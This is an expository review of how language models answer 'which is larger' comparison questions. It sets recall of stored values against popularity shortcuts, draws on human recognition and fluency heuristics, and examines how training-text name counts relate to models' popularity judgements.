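# Popularity and salience shortcuts in language-model answers to factual comparison questions

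## Comparison questions and the two ways to answer them

A comparison question names two entities and asks which ranks higher or lower on a measurable attribute, such as length, height, population or date of birth. An example is "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The Danube is about 2,850 km long and the Nile is more than twice that, so the answer is the Nile. Researchers put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the answers can be checked against records and the reasoning is simple.

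A model can arrive at "the Nile" through recall-then-compare, in which it recalls the length of each river, compares the two numbers and names the river with the larger one. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) describe these steps for a question about two footballers, Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi: retrieve the birth years 1985 and 1987, compare them, and select the answer that follows. They propose this as a possible mechanism and look for it in the internal activity of three models.

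The other way to answer doesn't use the rivers' lengths. The model names the Nile because it is the better-known river and well-known rivers tend to be long. Fame is a surface cue here, meaning a feature that can influence the choice without the attribute's value being used. Answering from a surface cue instead of from the values is called a shortcut.

Both routes produce the same word, so the answer alone cannot show which one the model took. Even when a model clearly favors the famous name, it may have failed to retrieve the facts, or it may have retrieved them and still chosen that name.

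A model may also get the Nile right in a third way, by having seen the sentence "the Nile is the longest river in the world" many times. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, the fullest study of comparison questions so far, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that this hardly matters for their tests, because they pair entities at random and nobody on the web has ever compared most of the resulting pairs. That seems right for two obscure rivers, but less so for the Nile, because a model that has memorised that one sentence can answer every length comparison that includes the river.

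### Facts held in a model's weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which turn text into predictions about what comes next. Training adjusts the weights over a vast body of text until the predictions are good. If a model completes "The length of the Danube is about" with the right figure, 2,850 km, it does so because training on many sentences about the Danube made that figure likely, not because someone entered it into a table for the model to consult. When researchers say that a model holds a fact in its weights, or that it "recalls" or "knows" the fact, they mean only that its weights make it likely to produce that fact.

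*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named the standard test "closed-book question answering". The model receives only the question, without an article to read or a search engine, so any correct answer must come from its parameters or from luck. The comparison questions discussed here are closed-book.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary small models with counterparts trained on anonymised text, which shows how much of this depends on having seen the names. On LAMA, a collection of short factual queries, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 34.7% correctly, while its counterpart answered 3.9%. Across all seven pairs, the ordinary models scored between 12.5% and 40.3%, and the models trained on anonymised text all scored below 4%.

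Storing a fact is different from being able to recall it, though, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. It counts a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, which is the sort of text that was probably in the model's training data. It counts a fact as known only if the model can answer four questions about it without the passage, two of which give the usual answer and ask for the usual subject. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without reasoning first. The standard is strict, since missing one of the four questions counts as a failure, and the test covers facts of all kinds, not just numbers. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that a model has encoded the lengths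 of both rivers but doesn't recall them when asked to compare the two.

Fame already affects recall at this stage. Calderon and colleagues found that the best models encoded little-known facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. A famous name can therefore help a model in two ways. The model can favour the name because it is famous, which is the shortcut, or it can retrieve the true value more easily, which is not. Doing better on famous rivers than on obscure ones therefore doesn't show that a model is using the shortcut.

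### Popularity, exposure and salience

Everyday talk of "famous names" runs together three things that researchers measure differently.

Popularity, or fame, is the amount of public attention an entity gets, usually measured by views of its Wikipedia page. Lehmann and colleagues use QRank, an index that a volunteer built from page-view logs to rank the entries of Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. The volunteer describes an early version in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Aggregate pageviews to Wikidata entities*. His program adds up each page's mobile and desktop views, then uses Wikidata to match pages about the same entity and combine their views into one total across all languages and Wikimedia projects.

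His sample counts, for two weeks in March 2019, illustrate what page views do and do not capture. The actor Luke Perry, who had died that month, drew 6.2 million views, while Donald Trump, then president of the United States, drew 209,174. Mountain View in California drew about twice as many views as Milton Keynes in England, although Milton Keynes has well over twice as many people. Page views reflect readers' curiosity, and deaths, elections and the addresses of technology companies attract it as readily as size does.

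Measuring page views over a longer period smooths out the spikes but leaves open which signals should count. Some researchers use more than page views. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' factual errors, also uses the number of links to an entity, the length of its Wikipedia page and the number of facts on record about it, among other things.

Exposure is how often an entity's names occur in a model's training text. It is closer than page views to what could shape the model's weights, since models aren't trained on page-view logs. It is also much harder to measure, because most developers do not release their training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could count names and aliases only because the makers of the OLMo models publish their full training text of 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of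 words).

Exposure and popularity usually rise together. Across 2,000 entities, Mozafari and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.755 between the two, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But they sampled only the most and least mentioned entities of each type, which inflates the correlation. It was 0.408 among the most-mentioned entities and only 0.101 among the least-mentioned. Popularity can also change after the training text ends. Public interest in Greenland might surge, for example, but a finished model's exposure to the name would stay the same.

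Salience is how strongly a name stands out to the model at the moment of answering. Fame can produce it, but so can the name's place in the question or its association with words such as "largest". There is no single gauge of salience, so researchers tend to measure its sources one at a time. For place in the question, they ask twice and swap the names. For association, Lehmann and colleagues turn to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) built so that words which keep similar company get similar lists. For rivers they average the vectors of "longest", "largest", "broadest", "deep" and "big" into one vector, **v⁺**, and those of "shortest", "smallest", "shallow", "narrow" and "tiny" into another, **v⁻**. A river with vector **e** then gets the score

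cos(**e**, **v⁺** − **v⁻**),

which is high when the name lies in the direction of the big words. By this score the Mystic River (113 km) outranks the Bega River (256 km). The vectors come from a separate public resource and not from the models under test, so the score is a stand-in for whatever associations the models themselves have.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared page-view popularity with signals of familiarity taken from 22 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.70. This correlation is high enough to make page views a usable proxy for a name's familiarity to a model, but controlling for page views does not control for everything that makes a name stand out.

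### How good a guide is fame?

If a model relied on fame alone, its accuracy would depend on what one might call cue alignment, the share of pairs in which a cue points to the entity with the higher value. Lehmann and colleagues report cue alignment for ten attributes. For each attribute, they took up to 1,000 of the most popular entities by QRank, sorted them by true value, split the list into a lower and an upper half, and paired every entity with one random entity from each half.

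| Entities | Attribute | Number of entities | Pairs in which popularity points to the larger | Pairs in which association with size words points to the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Population | 196 | 68% | 68% |
| Stadiums | Capacity | 999 | 65% | 51% |
| Cities | Population | 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| Peppers | Scoville heat units | 45 | 61% | 58% |
| Rivers | Length | 999 | 61% | 54% |
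| Universities | Enrolled students | 1,000 | 61% | 55% |
| People | Social-media followers | 999 | 58% | 52% |
| Mountains | Elevation | 997 | 56% | 52% |
| Buildings | Height | 1,000 | 50% | 55% |
| Chemical elements | Atomic number | 118 | 24% | 50% |

Fame is a useful guide to the answer when comparing countries, stadiums or cities, a weak one for mountains, and no guide for buildings. Buildings are famous for many reasons besides height. The Red Fort in Delhi, for example, is famous but only 33 m tall.

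The chemical elements are the exception. The best-known elements tend to have low atomic numbers, meaning few protons in the nucleus: hydrogen has one, carbon six and oxygen eight. Few people outside a laboratory could name the heaviest elements. Assuming that the more famous element has the higher atomic number is therefore wrong in about three pairs out of four. Fame is still informative, because always picking the *less* famous element would score about 76%, which is higher than the score from picking the more famous item for any other attribute in the table.

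Social-media follower counts and Wikipedia page views agree in 58% of pairs, which is surprisingly low because a follower count is very nearly a direct measure of fame. Presumably, the people readers look up on Wikipedia are often not the people users follow on Instagram. This is another reason not to treat page views as equivalent to fame.

These percentages apply to the popular entities on the lists, not to the world's cities or rivers in general. A small town gets onto a list of the thousand most popular cities by being famous for something other than its size. This selection weakens the link between fame and size, so the link might well be stronger among cities drawn at random. Countries have the highest percentage, and their list includes almost all of them, which fits this explanation, but a single case is weak evidence.

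A model that knew no populations and always chose the more famous city as the larger would get 63% of the city pairs right. Someone who expected such a model to score 50% might mistake the extra 13 points for knowledge of populations.

Mixtures of the two routes are harder to spot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model recalls both values correctly in a share *r* of pairs and falls back on fame in the rest, and that it recalls equally often whichever way fame points. If *a* is the cue alignment, then

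score = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*.

With *r* at one half, the model scores about 82% on cities, 75% on buildings and 62% on chemical elements. It recalls the values equally often for cities and elements, so its much higher score on cities doesn't mean it knows more about them.

We can avoid this problem by looking only at pairs in which fame and truth disagree, such as Mountain View and Milton Keynes. The shortcut always gives the wrong answer on those pairs, so the imaginary model's score is *r*, or 50%, for every attribute. On pairs where fame and truth agree, the model scores 100% however often it uses the shortcut, so the score doesn't show how it reached its answers. This is why Lehmann and colleagues also assemble a balanced set of questions, in which popularity points to the correct answer exactly half of the time.

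The wording of the question matters too. The 63% figure is for a model that treats fame as a sign of size, naming the famous city when asked for the larger one and the obscure city when asked for the smaller. A cruder model might name the famous city whatever the question. It would score 63% when asked for the larger city and 37% when asked for the smaller, for an average of 50%, which looks like guessing. Lehmann and colleagues ask for the larger entity in three of their six wordings and for the smaller in the other three, so finding the cruder habit in their data requires analyzing the two kinds of question separately.

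Even when a model wrongly picks the more famous item, that doesn't prove it took the shortcut, because it may have correctly compared two values, one of which was wrong. When Lehmann and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for the lengths of two rivers, it gave 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka. The true lengths are 49 km and 73 km. A model that compared its own figures would wrongly conclude that the Breg is longer, without relying on fame.

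## When relying on fame pays: the theory from human judgement

Psychologists put comparison questions to people long before anyone put them to language models, and some concluded that choosing the famous name is often sensible. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego, although the Germans knew much less about American cities. (San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego.) Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

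A dozen people can't establish much, but the pattern has turned up again. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) report in *The recognition heuristic* that about 60% of American students correctly said Detroit was larger than Milwaukee, compared with 90% of a similar German group. A BBC radio programme later asked its listeners the same question, and 65% in New York and 82% in London answered correctly.

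### The recognition heuristic

Goldstein and Gigerenzer propose that the Germans succeeded by using the recognition heuristic, a rule of thumb by which someone who recognises only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value. Recognising a name, in their sense, just means having come across it before, so someone who has heard of San Antonio and knows nothing else about it recognises it as fully as someone who grew up there. The rule doesn't help anyone who recognises both names or neither, which is why the Americans couldn't use it.

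The rule works only where recognition correlates with size. Goldstein and Gigerenzer suggest that news coverage creates this correlation, since large cities get more coverage and people learn names from it. They checked this on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, counting the articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each city and asking 67 Chicago residents which names they knew. Population correlated with mentions at 0.70, and recognition correlated more strongly with mentions (0.79) than with population (0.60). Essen and Dortmund, for example, are large but got little coverage, and their recognition rates were low. For a language model, the training text would take the place of the newspaper.

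To measure how good a guide recognition is, take all the pairs in which a person recognises exactly one object. If choosing that object gives *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones, the recognition validity is

α = *R* / (*R* + *W*).

Among 20 residents of Berlin, α averaged 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities, 0.85 for the ten highest mountains and 0.69 for the ten longest rivers.

People mostly choose as the rule predicts. Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 22 Chicago students every pair from the 25 or 30 largest German cities and had them mark the names they knew on a list. When students knew only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average, and no student chose the known city less than 73% of the time.

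### How knowing less can score more

The Germans' perfect score looks like a fluke until one works out what the rule implies for a whole test. Suppose the test consists of all pairs from *N* objects, of which a person recognises *n*. When the person recognises one object in a pair, the chance of a right answer is α. When the person recognises neither, it is one half. When the person recognises both, he or she must use other knowledge, and the chance of being right is the knowledge validity, β. Weighting each chance by the share of pairs it applies to gives the expected score:

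*f*(*n*) = 2 · (*n*/*N*) · ((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)) · α + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) · ((*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1)) · ½ + (*n*/*N*) · ((*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1)) · β

Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate this with a test on the 100 largest German cities, setting α at 0.8 and β at 0.6. A person who recognises 50 of the cities can expect the following:

| Pairs in which the person recognises | Number of pairs | Share of the test | Chance of a right answer | Contribution to the score |
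|---|---|---|---|---|
| One city | 2,500 | 50.5% | 80% | 40.4 points |
| Neither city | 1,225 | 24.7% | 50% | 12.4 points |
| Both cities | 1,225 | 24.7% | 60% | 14.8 points |
| **Total** | **4,950** | | | **67.6%** |

A person who recognises all 100 cities has to use the weaker knowledge on every pair and scores 60%. A person who recognises none guesses throughout and scores 50%. With these values, recognising 60 cities gives the highest score, about 68%.

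Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a less-is-more effect. If α and β stay the same however many names a person knows, the effect occurs exactly when α is greater than β, meaning that recognition alone is a better guide than further knowledge. If β were 0.9 in the example, someone who recognised every city would answer 90% of the questions correctly, and someone who recognised half of them only 75%.

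In practice α and β don't stay fixed, so Goldstein and Gigerenzer also simulated someone learning the names of the 83 German cities in order of fame. The effect persisted, although it shrank as they added facts that help predict population. With two such facts about every city, the simulated learner still did worse knowing all 83 cities than knowing only 23.

The effect is harder to find in people. In one experiment, 52 Chicago students averaged 71.1% on a test about American cities and 71.4% on one about German cities. The scores were essentially tied, even though the students whose recognition was tested knew only about half of the German names. In another experiment, 16 residents of Munich saw the same American city names once a week for four weeks. Their accuracy on a repeated set of questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, a drop that only just passes a lenient statistical test. A more convincing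 result from the same experiment is that, when choosing between a city they had first met in the laboratory and one they had never seen, they picked the laboratory city 74.3% of the time, although they had learned nothing about either city's population.

### When both names are familiar

Both names in a comparison question have usually appeared many times in a language model's training data, so the recognition heuristic, taken literally, rarely applies. The fluency heuristic is a closer match. Under this heuristic, a person who recognises both names but retrieves one faster infers that the name retrieved faster has the higher value.

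Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, measured how quickly 160 students could report whether they had heard of a name. They ignored differences under a tenth of a second, which people can hardly notice. The name recognized faster had the higher value in 66% of pairs of American cities, but in only 58% of pairs of German companies (ranked by revenue) or music artists (ranked by sales).

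Recognition was a better guide than speed in all five sets they tried. They argue that this is because a recognised name and an unrecognised one tend to differ greatly in fame, whereas two recognised names are both relatively famous, and the differences among such names are smaller and less informative. This may also help explain the modest cue alignment in Lehmann and colleagues' lists, which contain only the most popular entities of each kind.

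In a further study, 80 students compared pairs of American cities they recognised and chose the one they had recognised faster 74% of the time. A student who never used speed would still often choose that city, because the faster name is often the right answer. If the student is right with probability *p* and the faster name is right with probability *v*, the two will agree by coincidence in a share *pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*) of pairs. Hertwig and colleagues put this coincidental agreement at 59% for cities, so only the excess over 59% is evidence that speed influenced the choices. For companies, observed agreement was 63% against 53% expected by coincidence, and for music artists it was 68% against 52%. Correcting for coincidental agreement matters just as much for language models.

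Even the excess might reflect something that goes along with speed, such as how much the students knew about each name. Hertwig and colleagues therefore had 50 students count the syllables in some city names before comparing the cities' populations. In 55% of cases, the students chose the city whose syllables they had counted, compared with the 50% expected if counting had no influence. The effect is small, but the students couldn't have learned anything about population from counting syllables.

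A language model uses the same amount of computation on each token, whether the name is obscure or famous, so it has no direct counterpart to a person's hesitation. The idea that familiarity comes in degrees and can sway a choice between two known names still applies to models.

### Do people ignore what else they know?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer claimed that when a person recognises only one of two objects, recognition alone determines the choice. In their account, the person stops searching for information, and no further fact about the recognised object can reverse the choice. Psychologists call such a strategy noncompensatory because other cues cannot outweigh the one it uses.

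To test this, they taught 21 Chicago students that nine of the 30 largest German cities had a top-league football team, and that cities with a team were larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs. The students also learned which of eight well-known cities had teams. They then had to pick the larger of two cities, one they recognised but knew had no team and one they had never heard of. They chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases, and 12 of the 21 students did so every time.

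This result is weaker evidence than it looks because it can't show whether students ignored the football information or considered it and judged recognition the stronger cue. From what the students had learned, an unfamiliar city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team, so the football information favoured the unfamiliar city by only about 56 to 44. Recognition was right about 80% of the time for Chicago students judging German cities, so a student who carefully weighed both would still have chosen the recognised city.

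Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth tested a stronger cue in 2006. German participants compared American cities after learning whether some of the cities they recognised had an international airport. They chose the recognised city 98% of the time when it had an airport, 95% when they had no information, and 82% when they knew it had none. Richter and Späth took the fall to 82% as evidence against the noncompensatory claim. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reanalysed the results and argue that the average obscures individual behaviour, since most participants followed recognition on nearly every question even when they knew there was no airport. At least some people used the airport information. The others may have ignored it, as the claim predicts, but their answers don't prove this, because a person who considers the airport and still trusts recognition more would give the same answers.

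Other challenges are less successful. In 2003 Daniel Oppenheimer paired invented cities such as "Heingjing" with real places famous for something other than size, such as Chernobyl and Nantucket, and people chose the real place less than half of the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein answer that no real group of cities contains such pairs, so recognition has no definite validity there. They add that the heuristic is for unknown quantities, so someone who already knows that a place is small doesn't need to infer its size. This reply seems fair, though it narrows the theory. They also set aside experiments by Newell and Shanks and by Bröder and Eichler, partly because these created recognition by repeating names in the laboratory. Their own Munich experiment did the same, which makes this objection a little awkward, although they describe that experiment as a test of the theory's limits.

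Hertwig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, found that the faster people recognised an object, the more often they chose it over an unrecognised one, with correlations of about 0.3 in magnitude. This is a further difficulty for the theory, because speed shouldn't matter if recognition is all-or-nothing.

Much of the dispute persists because experimenters count how often choices *agree* with the heuristic, which is different from how often people *use* it. In *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use*, Castela, Kellen and colleagues (2014) instead use a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that estimates how often people take each of several possible routes to an answer. City sizes are by far the most popular test material, and *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* argues that it is hard to know how results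 from such a tidy task generalise to messier decisions.

### What the theory predicts of any answerer

Set aside whether the search stops early, and ask when an answerer who has both fame and some knowledge ought to follow fame. Suppose fame points to the right answer with probability *v*, knowledge does so with probability *k*, and the two go wrong independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds in favour of fame are

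*v*(1 − *k*) to *k*(1 − *v*).

Fame is the better bet exactly when *v* is greater than *k*. For Lehmann and colleagues' city pairs, *v* is 0.63. If the answerer's population figures are barely better than guesses, with *k* at 0.55, fame will be right in 58% of disagreements. If the figures are good, with *k* at 0.9, fame will be right in only 16%. (The independence assumption is generous, since an answerer might overestimate famous cities and so make the same mistake twice.)

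An answerer should therefore rely on fame more when fame predicts the attribute well, and less when the answerer's own figures are reliable. Where more famous items tend to have lower values, as with the atomic numbers of chemical elements, the answerer should favour the less famous name when asked which value is higher.

To some extent, people rely on recognition more when it is a better guide. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a study of Swiss cities in which choices agreed with recognition 89% of the time for population, where recognition's validity (α) was 0.86, but only 54% of the time for distance from the centre of Switzerland, where α was 0.51. Across 43 experimental conditions, the correlation between validity and agreement was 0.57. But Hertwig and colleagues' students chose the recognised music artist 93% of the time, although recognition was right in only 57% of those pairs. Perhaps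 they reasonably judged that famous musicians generally sell more records, but did not allow for the list containing only bestsellers.

People can rely on fame even when they have recalled the facts. Someone might recall the populations of two cities, doubt both figures, and choose the more famous city. This differs from the recognition heuristic, in which a person has heard of only one of the two cities and chooses it without trying to recall anything else about it. Experiments can test whether language models also fall back on fame when their numbers are poor.

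A search found no studies that test the recognition or fluency heuristic by name on a language model, though some may exist. The closest work covers other human heuristics. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, shows several effects known from people, including the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This differs from recognising a name. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024), a review, also highlights availability, along with representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype) and anchoring (being swayed by an initial number).

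Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a model recognising a name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) introduces *NameRank*, a measure that counts a name as recognised only if the model produces a specific fact about the entity that it could not have guessed. Goldstein and Gigerenzer would count that as recognition plus further knowledge, so the measure would miss a name that a model has encountered but knows nothing about.

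The study by Lehmann and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. It examines whether a model's answers follow popularity or the numbers the model itself recalls. Strictly speaking, the recognition heuristic doesn't cover this case, because a model that can state the lengths of two rivers can compare them without having to infer which is longer.

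## Training-text counts and what a model treats as famous

A model can favour the more famous name only if its weights encode differences in fame. Those differences most likely come from how often each name appears in the training text, which researchers can check for the OLMo models because their training text is public.

### Counting names and asking about popularity

Mozafari and colleagues indexed the full training text, about 27 terabytes, of two OLMo models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their search tool, Infini-gram, can count a phrase without scanning the whole text each time. They drew 5,000 random entities from Wikidata for each of five types (people, locations, organisations, works of art and products) and counted how often each entity's name and aliases appeared in the training text.

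Some aliases inflate an entity's count. Wikidata lists "us" as an alias of the United States, so counting every "us" in the training text would greatly overstate how often the country is mentioned. Mozafari and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 discard aliases that commonly refer to something else. For each type, they then kept the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, for a total of 2,000.

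They used two methods to ask the two models how popular these entities were. In the direct method, the model rated an entity from 0 to 1000, and they averaged three ratings. In the pairwise method, the model picked the more popular of two entities, and they took the majority of three answers. The pairwise method needed about 4.8 million prompts, which matches asking both models about every pair within a type, three times in each order. If they did this, any tendency to pick the first name should largely cancel out.

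To turn the pairwise choices into one score per entity, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each entity *i* a positive strength *sᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*).

An entity with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. Fitting finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. It can produce a ranking even from inconsistent choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When every pair is compared equally often, ranking by strength gives the same order as counting wins, so the model adds little here beyond a convenient scale.

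The table shows how closely each measure of popularity follows exposure, as a rank correlation averaged over the five types.

| Measure of popularity | All entities | 200 rarest of each type | 200 most frequent of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Direct ratings, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Direct ratings, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
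| Pairwise choices, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Pairwise choices, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Pairwise choices correlate more strongly with exposure than direct ratings do, and the larger model's judgements correlate more strongly with it than the smaller model's. For the larger model's pairwise choices, the correlation is highest for locations (0.857) and lowest for products (0.722).

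### Why the overall correlations are so high

Sampling only the extremes inflates the high correlations in the first column. A measure that ranked all 200 frequent entities above all 200 rare ones, but ordered each group at random, would still have a rank correlation with exposure of about 0.75, even though Paris could land anywhere among the frequent entities.

The arithmetic is short. The ranks from 1 to 400 have a variance of about 13,333. The two groups have average ranks of 100.5 and 300.5, and the distance between those averages accounts for 10,000 of that variance, or three quarters. For any measure that separates the groups perfectly, the overall correlation is

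¾ + ¼ × *w*,

where *w* is the average of its correlations within the two groups.

Page views, the smaller model's pairwise choices and the larger model's direct ratings are all close to 0.75. They contain some information about order within the groups, so they must place some entities in the wrong group. Dropping the 4,600 entities with mid-range counts from each type removed most of the hard cases.

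The last column is the most relevant to comparison questions. Lehmann and colleagues drew their cities and rivers from the most popular entities, so a model that relied on fame would usually have to rank two fairly well-known names. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.51 suggest that how famous the models treat a name as being loosely follows exposure among well-known names too.

### Do the judgements follow exposure or public attention?

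Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements align more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia page views. They don't test this directly, because they correlate exposure with the judgements and with page views, but never correlate the judgements with page views. If the correlation with exposure is 0.795 for the judgements and 0.755 for page views, the correlation between judgements and page views could be anything from about 0.20 to almost 1, so the judgements might align more closely with page views than with exposure.

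The results within the groups are better evidence. If the models' judgements were just page views with random error added, they would correlate with exposure less strongly than page views do. Among the rare entities they correlate more strongly, at 0.308 for the larger model's pairwise choices against 0.101 for page views. The judgements must therefore reflect something related to exposure that page views miss, as one would expect if the training counts shaped them. This is still a correlation, and nobody retrained a model with the counts changed.

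The larger model's pairwise choices lose their advantage over page views as a measure of exposure when places are well known. Among the 200 most frequent locations, exposure correlates at 0.701 with page views and at 0.696 with the model's choices. Among the rarest locations, the correlations are −0.022 and 0.241. Page views are thus a reasonable stand-in for exposure in questions about famous cities but useless for villages.

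### More popular does not mean larger

The models in this study answered questions only about which entity was more popular, not which was larger, longer or older. The results show that the models have a usable fame signal, but a model could have one and not use it when comparing populations. Showing that the signal affects comparisons requires a different experiment, such as the one in which Lehmann and colleagues found an effect of popularity while balancing whether the recalled numbers were right.

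The influence could also run the other way, with a recalled population producing the judgement of fame. The pairwise prompt asked for a short justification, which the answer format placed before the choice, so a model might write that a city has nine million inhabitants and conclude that it must be popular. This seems a real possibility for places, since size is an obvious reason for a place to be well known.

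*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* reports that models' statements about their own knowledge reflect general patterns in training text rather than their actual knowledge. A model might therefore treat a name as famous without being able to state any facts about it.

### How well do page views stand in for familiarity?

The average correlation of 0.70 that Abdallah and colleagues found between page views and models' familiarity with a name comes from a simple test. For a name made up of the tokens *t₁* to *t_L*, they calculated

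Fam = (1/*L*) × Σ log P(*tₖ* | the tokens before *tₖ*),

which is the average log-probability the model gives to each piece of the name, with no question around it. The correlation with page views ranged from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.85 for the one with 32 billion.

This familiarity score also reflects how predictable a name's wording is. A name made of common words gets a high probability whether or not its bearer is well known, and the later pieces of a long name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. Some of the score's disagreement with page views may come from these effects rather than from a real difference in fame.

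Some researchers measure an entity's frequency by its number of entries in a database such as Wikidata, but this is a much worse stand-in for training-text counts than page views. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) compared these entry counts with name counts in Dolma, an earlier OLMo training collection, for all the entities in a large subset of Wikidata, and found a rank correlation of only 0.255. The name counts add up the hits for every listed alias, so ambiguous names may have weakened the correlation. The paper also included entities of middling frequency, which makes 0.255 hard to compare with the 0.755 for page views.

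### Frequent names also improve recall

These counts are hard to interpret mainly because models recall famous names better. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answer questions about rarely mentioned entities less accurately, and others soon confirmed this using page views to measure popularity. But these studies used different questions for famous and obscure entities, and the questions about obscure ones might have been harder.

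*COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asks the same question about a frequent and a rare entity of the same kind, such as two universities. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote a multiple-choice question that fits both entities but has a different answer for each. The dataset contains 283,455 pairs. The model being tested sees one entity at a time, and the paper compares its scores on the two versions. These aren't comparison questions in the sense used here, because the model never has to say which of two entities has more of something.

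Every model did worse on the rare entities. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3 8B fell from 75.6% to 61.0% and GPT-4o from 93.9% to 86.5%. These models are from 2024, but Calderon and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and Gemini-3 show that fame still affects recall in much stronger models.

Zong and colleagues then rechecked the answers that were correct but uncertain, or wrong but confident. The model got credit only if it correctly judged all four of a set of separate statements as true or false. GPT-4o's scores fell to 79.9% for frequent entities and 55.9% for rare ones, so the gap grew from about 7 points to 24. They take this as a sign that knowledge of rare entities is less robust. But part of the growth may be arithmetic, because a model that judges each statement correctly 93.9% of the time judges all four correctly 78% of the time, while a model that is right 86.5% of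 the time does so 56% of the time.

Another weakness is that the study calls an entity "frequent" if it has many relations in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. He and colleagues found that Wikidata counts match text counts poorly, so the study shows that models know more about well-documented entities, which is a little different from showing an effect of exposure in training.

He et al. measured exposure more directly, by counting names in the training text. They also held the fact constant by taking relations that work in both directions, such as marriage, and asking about each fact both ways. OLMo2-13B, for example, accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but rejected the reverse. For married couples in which one person's names occurred over 100,000 times and the other's under 1,000 times, OLMo2-32B accepted 71% of the facts with the frequent name first and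 45% with the rare name first. The 26-point gap shrank to 18 and then 9 points as the rarer name became more common, and it disappeared when both people's names occurred over 100,000 times.

Both versions express the same fact, so a difference in obscurity between facts can't explain the gap. But all the facts in the test were true, so a model that is more likely to say "yes" whenever a famous name comes first would produce the same pattern. The effect is also uneven. For places that border each other, it was negligible in OLMo2-32B when the rarer name had fewer than 1,000 occurrences, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite tendency.

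### Which count matters?

A question may use a rare name for an entity that appears often in the model's training text. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied thousands of such cases in ten models with public training text. When the question used the title of the entity's Wikipedia article, the total count across all the entity's names predicted accuracy even after they controlled for the title's own count, with partial correlations of 0.10 to 0.20. The title's own count added almost nothing. When the question used an alias, both counts usually helped predict accuracy. These results support adding up counts across aliases, as Mozafari and colleagues did, although the correlations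 are small.

How often a name appears in training text also differs from how often the fact in question appears. A city might appear in a million football reports that never mention its population. *NanoKnow* (2026) instead counted the training documents that contained the answer to each question. A small model was more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. In *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), model size and the amount of training text on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in how well 16 models recalled scholarly references.

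*MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with fictional ones and measured how much worse OLMo-3-7B-Think answered questions about the documents. The drop had no clear relation to how often the original names occurred in the training text (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). But the model was given the document with each question, so this tested reading more than recall.

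### What better recall does to a comparison

Suppose a model never uses fame. It retrieves the right value for 90% of frequent entities and 60% of rare ones, compares the values when it has both, and otherwise guesses. If the two retrievals are independent, it will have both values for 81% of pairs of frequent entities and 36% of pairs of rare ones. It will then score about 90% on the frequent pairs and 68% on the rare ones, a gap of more than 20 points even though it uses no shortcut.

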